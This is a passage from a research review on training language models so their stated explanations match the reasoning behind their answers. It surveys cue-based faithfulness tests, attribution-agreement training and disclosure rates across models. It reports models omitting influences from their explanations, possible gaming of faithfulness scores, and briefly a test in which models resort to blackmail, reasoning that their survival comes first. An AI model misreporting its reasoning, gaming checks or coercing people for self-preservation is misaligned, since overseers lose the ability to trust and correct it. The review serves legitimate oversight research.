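# Training penalties for mismatch between a model's reasoning and its explanation

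## What does it mean for an explanation to match a model's reasoning?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It can answer a question and also write an explanation of why it gave that answer. Ordinary training does little to make the explanation match the computation that produced the answer. It favours explanations that resemble good human ones or that people rate highly, and a false explanation can meet both criteria. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure the mismatch between explanation and reasoning during training, and to penalise it by adding a term called a mismatch penalty to the training objective. A reward for agreement is the same term with the sign reversed.

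*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives an example of the problem. The researchers asked a model what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate: magical, closed, broken or open. The model reasoned that the path must be complete and correctly chose "closed". When they added a line of metadata to the prompt that marked "open" as the answer, the model wrote that electricity needs an unobstructed path, so the path must be open. Its reasoning didn't mention the metadata. Someone who saw only the second response would probably think the model had misunderstood circuits, even though the researchers had changed only the metadata.

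The tag is a cue, a phrase in the prompt that may sway the answer. The term in much of the literature is "hint". The steps the model wrote before its answer are its chain of thought.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. The remark about unobstructed paths is at least somewhat plausible but is a poor account of why the answer changed. "I chose open because a tag in the prompt marked it" would be faithful but completely unconvincing as an argument about circuits.

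Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Human-written explanations and human ratings are therefore unsuitable as training targets for faithfulness, because they teach a model to be convincing.

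They expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation is an approximation that loses information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both terms and adds a third, utility, for whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

### Reporting what drove the answer, and depending on the written reasoning

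"Faithfulness" can mean two things, which *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026) calls explanatory and causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reports what drove the answer. A chain of thought has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on it, so that different written reasoning would have led to a different answer.

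An explanation can be accurate without affecting the answer, or affect the answer without being complete. Suppose the model took "open" straight from the tag and, when asked why, wrote "I went by the tag". This post-hoc explanation is true, but it came after the answer and so could not have caused it. Now suppose the tag led the model to write about unobstructed paths, and that reasoning led it to "open". Deleting that reasoning would change the answer, so the answer does depend on it, but the reasoning leaves out the tag's influence.

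This second situation is not hypothetical. Zaman and Srivastava tested for it by mixing and matching. Write $x$ for the question and $x_h$ for the question with a cue, $c$ for the reasoning the model wrote without the cue and $c_h$ for the reasoning it wrote with it, and $p_h$ for the probability of the answer that the cue points to. Then

- the direct effect of the cue is $p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$: add the cue, keep the old reasoning;
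- the indirect effect is $p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$: leave the cue out, but paste in the reasoning that it produced.

When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models and all three sets of questions, even though the pasted reasoning never mentioned the professor. With metadata cues, the direct effect was generally larger. The sentence about unobstructed paths may therefore have influenced the answer less than reasoning prompted by a professor's opinion would have, though we can't tell from averages what happened in a single case.

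In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tracked the same effect sentence by sentence. They collected 40 multiple-choice problems on which a cue, a professor's supposed opinion, swayed a reasoning model. For each problem, they picked one chain of thought that followed the cue without mentioning it. They cut the chain off after its first sentence, then its second, and so on, and had the model complete each partial chain 100 times from a prompt without the cue. The share of completions that gave the cued answer mostly rose gradually along the chain, with no single sentence responsible. The cue had biased many small choices, such as whether to backtrack. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the cue was present.

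### How training changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are usually billions of numbers. Training adjusts them in small steps to lower a **loss**, a number that rises as the model does worse on its examples. A **regularisation term** is a quantity added to the loss to favour some solutions over others that do the task about equally well. A classic one is the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages large values. A coefficient, usually written λ, sets how heavily the term counts. A mismatch penalty is a regularisation term that measures disagreement between the model's explanation and its reasoning.

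**Supervised fine-tuning** trains an existing model further on examples of the output the developer wants. The loss for each example is the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6, so tokens the model gave a low probability have the most effect on training. Someone has to write the right output first, which is difficult for faithful explanations because the right output depends on what influenced this particular model.

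**Preference optimisation** needs only pairs of outputs, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

for a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when the model, compared with the frozen copy, shifts probability towards the preferred output and away from the rejected one. A developer could pair an explanation that names an influential cue with one that omits it. Cheah and colleagues point out the trouble with this: whether an explanation is faithful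 depends on the model's own decisions, so nobody can compute the pairs once and reuse them for another model, or even for the same model later in training.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by scoring whatever the model produces as it trains. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the trainer samples several outputs for one prompt, gives each a reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Outputs with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely. Suppose the model follows a cue and then writes four explanations. The one that names the cue earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so that explanation scores +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. If none of the four names the cue, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt,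 so GRPO has very little to reinforce in a model that almost never names its cues.

**KL divergence** measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose a model answers "open" with probability 0.8 when the tag is present and 0.3 when it is absent, and "closed" otherwise. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.53. Swapping the two gives 0.58, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. Identical distributions give zero. Trainers often use KL divergence in reinforcement learning to penalize a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. It can also compare answers before and after some change, as Macar and colleagues did in a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail. The models' reasoning included declarations such as "My survival takes precedence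 over other ethical considerations". When the researchers resampled until that content stayed out of the reasoning, the KL divergence between the distributions of final actions was only about 0.001 to 0.003, so the stated motive had almost no bearing on the decision.

### The general objective

Most of the methods in this field are some version of

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, D\big(m(\theta),\, e(\theta)\big)$$

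where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $m$ is a measurement of the reasoning, $e$ is a reading of the explanation and $D$ is the distance between them. With λ at zero this is ordinary training. With λ very large, the model may give up accuracy for the sake of agreement. In reinforcement learning the same penalty comes off the reward.

The formula doesn't specify the measurement $m$, the distance, or which parameters the penalty may change. The measurement could be an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. It could also be a counterfactual test, which changes the input and checks whether the answer changes, or it could come from the model's internal activations. In every case, $m$ is a proxy for reasoning that nobody can observe directly. The distance could be a KL divergence or a binary score for agreement. If the penalty can change the parameters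 that produce the answer, it can alter the answer as well as the explanation.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) makes these choices unusually easy to see. Its method, CREDIT, gives a model a question along with outside information, such as a user's suggested answer, and asks it to end its response with a line naming whatever it relied on.

1. To measure influence, they ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer originally but gives it at most once in the four reruns, the suggestion counts as influential. If it gives that answer three or four times anyway, or never adopted the suggestion, the suggestion counts as non-influential. They throw out the cases in between.
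2. They then rewrite only the last line so that it agrees with the measurement, and leave the model's reasoning and answer as they were.
3. Finally they fine-tune the model on the corrected responses, using LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

This method puts the measurement directly into the target text and uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss in place of $D$, with no separate penalty term. Small choices affected the results. When only the last line counted towards the loss, the model learned to write that line but stopped giving a final answer in 109 of 120 responses.

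### Three ways the penalty can fall

Suppose training works and $D$ comes down. The number does not reveal what moved.

*The explanation changed to fit the reasoning.* Most people who propose such training have this outcome in mind, and training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with CREDIT seems to have had this effect. On the test questions, the model's closing line failed to credit an influential suggestion 100% of the time before training and 14% of the time after. The model remained about as easy to sway. On a larger set of questions, a wrong suggestion turned a correct answer wrong in 19% of cases before training and 18% after.

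*The reasoning changed to fit the explanation.* An explanation that leaves out the metadata tag becomes true if the model stops following tags. That could be an improvement, and some methods aim for it by trying to make the answer depend on what the model has written. But a model might also shift towards answers that are just easier to explain. A change in a model's answers while it is being trained to explain them is called drift. In one of the DeepSeek models that Zhou and colleagues trained, the rate at which wrong suggestions overturned correct answers dropped from 51% to 40%, although the training targets weren't designed to reduce it. Each figure is based on fewer than a hundred questions, so some of the drop may be chance. Because of shifts like this, Zhou and colleagues measure influence again on each trained model instead of reusing the old labels.

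A model can score well on $D$ without its explanations matching its reasoning. If $D$ counts only omissions, a model can bring it to zero by naming every cue in every explanation. Counting false mentions as well prevents this, but other loopholes remain. Zhou and colleagues scored a rule that attributes the answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two agree. The rule uses no knowledge of the model, yet it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.50. It does well because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggested answer on their own. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, where a user would most want to know whether it had an influence, the rule does no better than chance. Cheah and colleagues worried about a cruder trick, in which the model copies long stretches of the prompt into its explanation so that the cue's words are certain to appear.

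The same worry applies to tests that check a model's outputs against each other. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) reason that if a model lists certain words as important to its prediction, it should be unable to make that prediction when those words are removed. Failing such a test counts against an explanation, but passing shows only that the model is self-consistent, and a self-consistent model can still give unfaithful explanations.

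### How often current models leave cues out

Models' explanations quite often leave out information that influenced their answers, at least in the text that users see. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported results for eleven leading models on 1,708 questions that came with a user's suggestion. Every prompt asked the model to name any information its answer depended on. Nine models credited the suggestion in 1% to 31% of the cases where it influenced their answer. The table shows three of those nine, followed by the two exceptions.

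| Model | Credits the suggestion when it was influential | Credits it when it was not | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 126 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 207 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 184 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 270 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 282 |

GPT-5 mini has the highest disclosure rate, but its explanations are hardly more informative than the other models', because it attributes its answer to the user's suggestion nearly as often when the suggestion made no difference. Most wrong suggestions don't change leading models' answers. On trivia questions they did so in 0.6% to 5.9% of cases, so failures to disclose this influence concern a minority of answers.

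A model's chain of thought often mentions influences that its final answer leaves out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, once plain and once with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. A cue counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it pointed to. Across 10,276 such switches, the chain of thought acknowledged the cue 69.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% when the cue claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it claimed that the model itself had given that answer before. Young's follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), used keyword matching to compare the reasoning with the final answer. The cue appeared in the reasoning but not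 the answer in 55.4% of influenced cases, and in neither in 11.8%.

Those tests put the cue in plain view. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) varied where the cue appeared and how explicit it was. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in one model to 77 in another. Models that work as agents take in much of their information through tools,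 so simpler tests may make them look more faithful than they are.

None of these percentages is very reliable as an absolute figure. Young's 69.7% comes from one judge model, and a different classification procedure gave 82.6% for the same cases. A separate paper, Young (2026), argues that faithfulness as currently measured is not an objective property of a model. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post about cue tests on thirty models, also reports that Claude 3 Opus, acting as judge, found significantly less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts. The post found that the GPT-5.6 models follow wrong cues fairly often and rarely mention them, though only summaries of these models' reasoning were available.

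Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a cue does not show that an explanation is unfaithful. A chain of thought compresses a lot of computation into a few sentences, they say, so it may be incomplete without being false. To support this, they sampled many chains for the same question. For one small model with a professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. With metadata cues, extra samples from the small models barely raised that chance. The distinction between incomplete and false seems right, but it offers little help to a user who sees only one explanation. The objection is more persuasive as advice about training, where they warn against rewarding models for mentioning planted cues, which are influences the researcher already knew about.

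## Can training make an explanation rest on the same inputs as the answer?

One way to build a mismatch penalty is to compute input attributions for both the answer and the explanation, then penalise the difference between them. The idea grew out of work on small classifiers, where an outside tool, rather than the model, produced the explanation.

### Origins: penalties on small classifiers

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, wanted to stop classifiers from relying on misleading features. Their attribution was the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. A person marks the features that shouldn't matter, and training penalises any gradient there:

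$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers over examples $n$ and classes $k$, and the last penalizes large parameters. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.

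The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When they penalised gradients inside the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on unmodified digits. The penalty changed the network's reasoning to match what a person considered good reasons, which was possible because the researchers knew where the squares were.

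Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, came closer to a mismatch penalty. They started from LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The coefficients of the fit are the attributions. If the fit is poor, so is the explanation, and Plumb and colleagues added an estimate of that error to the loss. At each training step they

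1. sample points close to a training example,
2. compute the network's prediction at each point,
3. fit a linear function to those predictions, and
4. penalise the network by the mean squared gap between the function and the predictions.

The network becomes more nearly linear around its training examples. On seven regression datasets, the error of the explanations fell by at least about a quarter and often by more than half, with little change in accuracy. The explanations were also more useful to people. When 54 participants had to raise a predicted house price by changing one feature at a time, the average number of changes fell from 11.45 to 8.00. Training lowered the penalty and improved the explanations by replacing the network with one that was easier to explain. This helps someone who can choose the model, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to understand an existing one.

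### How attribution methods score a text

LIME works on text by masking words at random. Two other methods matter for what follows. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight path from an empty baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. For a model output $F$, feature $i$ receives

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

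and the scores of all the features sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Shapley values come from game theory. If the words of a text are revealed one at a time, a word's Shapley value is the change in the output when that word appears, averaged over every possible order. For example, a classifier reading "not good" might give these probabilities that the review is positive: 0.5 with both words masked, 0.9 with only "good" visible, 0.3 with only "not" visible, and 0.1 with both visible. Revealing "good" first raises the probability by 0.4, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.2, so its Shapley value is +0.1. For "not" the changes are −0.2 and −0.8, which average −0.5. The two values sum to −0.4, the total change from 0.5 to 0.1.

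A cruder method removes one word at a time from the full text. It gives "good" a score of −0.2, because the probability of a positive verdict is 0.3 without the word and 0.1 with it. So two reasonable methods give opposite answers about whether "good" made that verdict more or less likely, even though the example has no noise, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is there.

Computing exact Shapley values requires every subset of the words, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra word, so practical methods use a sample of the subsets. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proved that LIME's linear fit recovers Shapley values if the masked samples are given one particular set of weights. With other weights, LIME's results can differ from Shapley values.

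### Measuring agreement: CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, applied this to explanations that language models write. Their measure, CC-SHAP, estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each input token $j$ and divides it by $\sum_i |\phi_i|$, which puts the answer and the explanation on a common scale. Since the answer and the explanation usually have several tokens each, CC-SHAP averages each input token's scores over the tokens of the answer, and separately over those of the explanation. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites.

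The evaluation covered 11 open models, with 100 examples per task. On the three tasks in the main comparison, the models' average scores were between −0.21 and 0.35, mostly close to zero. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions. Scoring one example took around four minutes, which is far too slow for a training loop that needs many thousands of scores.

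Parcalabescu and Frank call this a measure of self-consistency. In their view, a faithful explanation must draw on the same input tokens as the answer, but an explanation that does so may still be unfaithful. They are clearly right that shared tokens don't guarantee faithfulness, because CC-SHAP compares what the two texts depended on and does not measure whether the explanation states it. In the earlier example, a model chose "open" because of a metadata tag and then wrote about unobstructed paths. If the tag also pushed it towards that explanation, the answer and the explanation rest on the same token and the score is high, even though the explanation never mentions the tag.

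The first half is more doubtful. Suppose a model truthfully writes "the professor's opinion made no difference to me". It could hardly have written that if the prompt hadn't mentioned a professor, so the explanation depends heavily on words that didn't affect the answer. A true explanation would therefore lose points. Explanations that discuss rejected options have the same problem, though perhaps less severely.

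Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether CC-SHAP and other measures score faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones. To know which explanations were faithful, they edited facts stored in models. In one edited copy of a model, the singer Rihanna is stored as a researcher, and in another she is stored as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good measure should score that explanation higher than "she is a lawyer" for the first copy.

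For explanations written after the answer, CC-SHAP ranked the faithful one higher in 34.5% to 89.8% of pairs, depending on the task and the model. Guessing would give 50%, and six of the eight results lay between 46.6% and 56.0%. Both extremes came from a task about capital cities, on which the edits had worked least reliably, so they are probably weak evidence about the measure. None of the other measures beat guessing on every task and model either. The models were small, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves to fit the edits, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who plans to use such a score as a training target.

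### Training on agreement between rankings

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used a score of this kind to train two small open models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science.

1. The model answers, and LIME estimates how much each token of the question contributed. The quantity that LIME explains is the log-probability of the whole answer text.
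2. The researchers show the model its own answer and ask why it made that choice. They sample five different explanations.
3. LIME scores the tokens of the question again for each explanation, this time by their contribution to the log-probability of the explanation's text.
4. Spearman rank correlation compares the ranking of tokens for the answer with the ranking for each explanation.
5. The explanation with the highest correlation becomes the preferred output and the one with the lowest the rejected output. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

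Admoni and colleagues replaced Shapley values with LIME, which reduced the computation enough to score 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations. They also ran the whole procedure with a version of integrated gradients instead of LIME.

Spearman correlation ignores the size of the attributions and looks only at their order. For $m$ tokens, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of token $i$, it is

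$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

For example, a question's five tokens might rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for an explanation. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Admoni and colleagues preferred this correlation to cosine similarity because it separated the five explanations of an answer more clearly, which gives DPO more to learn from.

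In one example, the model picks "windy" in a question about sails. Its highest-scoring explanation, with a correlation of 0.25, is that wind fills sails. The lowest-scoring one, at 0.08, is about calm seas. The higher-scoring explanation does look like the better account, but a reader judging plausibility would have picked it too.

### Did the explanations change, or the answers?

DPO trained the model only on explanations, but it may also have changed what the answers depend on. Admoni and colleagues tested for this by combining the original and tuned models in three ways: the original model both answers and explains, the original answers and the tuned model explains, or the tuned model does both. The table gives mean rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for models tuned and tested on the same set of questions. ECQA contains common-sense questions, and ARC-Easy is the easier of two sets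 of science questions.

| Model | Questions | Attribution method | Neither part tuned | Only explainer tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECQA | LIME | 18.2 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | LIME | 12.0 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECQA | Integrated gradients | 42.5 | 42.7 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | Integrated gradients | 45.6 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ECQA | LIME | 22.5 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
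| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Easy | LIME | 20.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ECQA | Integrated gradients | 36.7 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Easy | Integrated gradients | 43.2 | 44.0 | 46.2 |

With LIME, nearly all of the larger model's improvement came from the new explainer. The smaller model gained 2.2 points on ECQA with LIME, but only about 0.1 points remained when the original model supplied the answers, so most of that improvement also required the answering model to change.

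Admoni and colleagues attribute the weaker results in the middle column to a mismatch between an untuned answerer and a tuned explainer, and they regard the last column as showing the method at its best. The extra gain has at least two possible causes. The answers and explanations may agree more because they come from one network and share its quirks. Or the answers may have come to depend on whatever words the explanations depended on, which would be drift. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5% of its original value, but that doesn't rule out drift, because a model can keep its accuracy and still reach its answers differently. The middle column is the relevant one for someone who wants an existing model explained.

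Results on new kinds of questions show the same pattern. Admoni and colleagues tuned the 8B model on ECQA and tested it with LIME on CODAH, a set of sentence-completion questions. The correlation rose from 19.5 to 21.6 with both parts tuned, but fell to 18.3 with only the explainer tuned. On these questions, the tuned model was more consistent with itself but slightly worse at explaining the original model.

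All of these changes are small. A correlation of 0.206 still means that the importance of each word in the question differs greatly between the answer and the explanation. On the same questions, picking the best of five explanations from the untuned model gave 0.313, far above the tuned model's average of 0.206. That selection takes six LIME runs per question, each with 500 altered inputs, and because LIME samples at random, some of the best explanation's advantage will be luck. But a developer who trusts the score and has enough computing power would do better to select explanations than to train on them.

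Two further experiments make the result look fragile. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred explanations, without the rejected ones. The mean correlation fell from 18.2 to 11.4 with the explainer tuned and to 10.7 with both parts tuned. If high-scoring explanations had some quality that a model could copy, this training should have helped at least a little. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast between good and bad explanations is essential. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why imitating the best explanations lowered the correlation.

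The other experiment applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer. The worst explanation's score went from 10.83 to 10.87, the best explanation's score went from 36.98 to 37.02, and the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. Admoni and colleagues present this as the same pattern at a smaller size. Their Llama scores have margins of about 0.3, so the two rises of 0.04 are better described as no change.

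### Does the gain survive a different attribution method?

If training had taught the models to explain from the inputs that drove the answer, their scores should also have improved at least somewhat under another attribution method. Admoni and colleagues tested this by tuning models with integrated gradients and scoring them with LIME. Across eight comparisons, the mean rank correlation changed by between −0.5 and +0.4 points, with margins of around 0.5. They report the same lack of transfer when tuning with LIME and scoring with integrated gradients. They conclude that self-consistency is "multidimensional", with each method measuring differently which inputs matter.

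They also compared how LIME and integrated gradients rank the same five explanations, over 10,880 ECQA questions. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would share their top item 20% of the time, and their top three would overlap by 60% on average. To the precision reported, the methods therefore agreed about as often as chance, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. An explanation that LIME labels "preferred" is close to a random pick when judged by integrated gradients, so it would be surprising if training on such labels had transferred.

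Admoni and colleagues think the models did not learn to exploit quirks of one method. Training used only the rank correlation, but cosine similarity also improved, by up to 92.8%. They argue that exploiting noise would have made cosine similarity worse.

The 92.8% increase is from about 1.1 to 2.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. On the 8B model with LIME, the mean cosine score on ECQA rose from 8.05 to 8.10 when only the explainer was tuned. It reached 9.72 only when the answering model had also changed.

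The argument also has a logical gap. Both scores are computed from the same two lists of attributions, so anything that makes the lists more alike can raise both. Suppose a question has three content words, with attributions of 3, 1 and 2 for the answer and 1, 3 and 2 for the explanation. The rank correlation is −1 and the cosine similarity is 0.71. If training then makes both outputs sensitive to two words of the standard instruction, with attributions of 8 and 6 in each list, the rank correlation over all five words rises to 0.6 and the cosine similarity to 0.96, even though the attributions for the content words match no better than before. There is no evidence that this happened in the experiments, but a higher cosine score doesn't rule it out.

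Their own fine-tuning experiment is another reason for caution. Supervised fine-tuning of both parts cut the rank correlation from 18.2 to 10.7, while the mean cosine score rose slightly, from 8.05 to 8.19. A higher cosine score is therefore weak evidence that agreement has improved.

Earlier work on images showed that training can reshape attributions without affecting performance. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a test in which an added loss term pushed a classifier's input gradients towards a meaningless patch in the top left corner of every image. Accuracy stayed the same. The attributions from SmoothGrad and GradCAM also changed heavily, although the loss term did not target either method. A change that spreads to other measures therefore does not necessarily indicate better reasoning.

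The gains did not hold up under a different attribution method, which was the more independent check. That doesn't prove gaming, since methods can disagree for legitimate reasons, as the "not good" example shows. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, there are even proofs that the scores can fail to predict how a model responds to changed inputs. But the result does limit the claim to slightly more agreement between explanations and answers about the inputs ranked as important by LIME or integrated gradients, depending on which method supplied the training labels. Removing the top-ranked words and seeing whether the answer changes would have tested more directly whether either method's list was right.

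### Training a model to name its most influential word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a test of that sort. Their explanations are only one word long, which makes them crude, but what the explanation states has to be right. For a text $x$ and the model's own prediction $\hat y$, they measured the influence of each word $w$ by replacing it with a "redacted" marker:

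$$I(w) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$$

The word whose removal causes the largest drop becomes the training label. If a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative and "hate" has the most influence, they fine-tune the model to give one of three kinds of explanation. In the attribution style, it names the word "hate". In the redaction style, it rewrites the sentence with that word blanked out. In the counterfactual style, it changes the word so that the prediction should flip, as in "I love waking up early". This method is closely related to that of Zhou and colleagues, who also removed part of the input and checked how the answer changed.

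The researchers trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters separately on each style and on three tasks: the sentiment of tweets, whether one sentence implies another, and the topic of news headlines. Each run used 50,000 constructed explanations, and the loss was computed only on the explanation's tokens. An explanation passes the test if the model's prediction changes when the text is edited as the explanation indicates.

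The pass rate rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. When naming the key word in a tweet, the 7B model went from 12.0% to 30.0% and the 13B model from 14.0% to 25.5%. The trained models' scores are fairly close to the highest achievable, which is low because often no single word can flip a prediction. The constructed labels passed only 34.2% of the time for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model. Those rates are roughly the ceiling because, with two possible sentiments, the word that lowers the prediction's probability most is also the word most likely to flip it.

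The labels and the test use the same redaction step, so a high pass rate mainly shows that the models learned their labels. The test is not entirely circular, because redacting a word changes the input and the test checks how that affects the answer. A bigger worry is that training changed the answers. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but in their figures for the attribution style on news headlines, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. These large drops are drift, since the loss never applied directly to the answers.

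Drift matters because the test counts flipped predictions. A model that gives two labels similar probabilities flips more easily, so it can pass more often while naming the same words. The control runs suggest that the answering model affects the score. When Doi and colleagues trained the 7B model only on the headlines' correct topics, without explanations, its pass rate for naming the key word fell from 24.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because its predictions had become more confident and harder to flip. Recomputing the most influential words on each trained model would show how much of the gain came from better explanations.

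For two of the explanation styles, the scores before and after training also come from different sets of examples. Doi and colleagues discarded any explanation that broke the format, and untrained models often broke it. The 13B model's pass rate for counterfactual explanations of tweets rose from 30.3% to 59.5%, but the first figure covers 1,072 usable cases and the second 4,516. The examples on which an untrained model follows the format may well be unusual. This is much less of a concern for the attribution style, which had 4,618 usable tweets before training and 4,964 after.

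Attribution-style training also carried over best to new settings. When the models could name as many words as they liked, the 7B model improved from 21.6% to 45.1% and the 13B model from 23.4% to 43.5%, although they had trained only on naming single words. Training the 13B model on tweets raised its pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence-implication task and 4.4 on headlines. Doi and colleagues found that models trained in the other two styles struggled on new tasks.

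The study's conclusions about transfer between styles are more optimistic. A 13B model that had learned to name the key word in tweets also did better than the untrained model at blanking it out and at rewriting the sentence to reverse the verdict. This is the study's most interesting claim, because naming a word and rewriting a sentence look like quite different tasks, and a trick for one shouldn't help much with the other. The evidence is thin, though. The model produced usable redactions for only 175 of 5,000 tweets, and the equivalent test on news headlines left only one usable case.

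Doi and colleagues also checked whether the model had learned to name a fixed list of words. On tweets it favoured words such as "not", "hate" and "love", and on headlines, which it hadn't trained on, it favoured words such as "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks", so it adapts to the task. But most people would guess the same words without knowing anything about the model, and a model that had only learned to spot words typical of a label would name them too.

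## Can a model be rewarded for naming what changed its answer?

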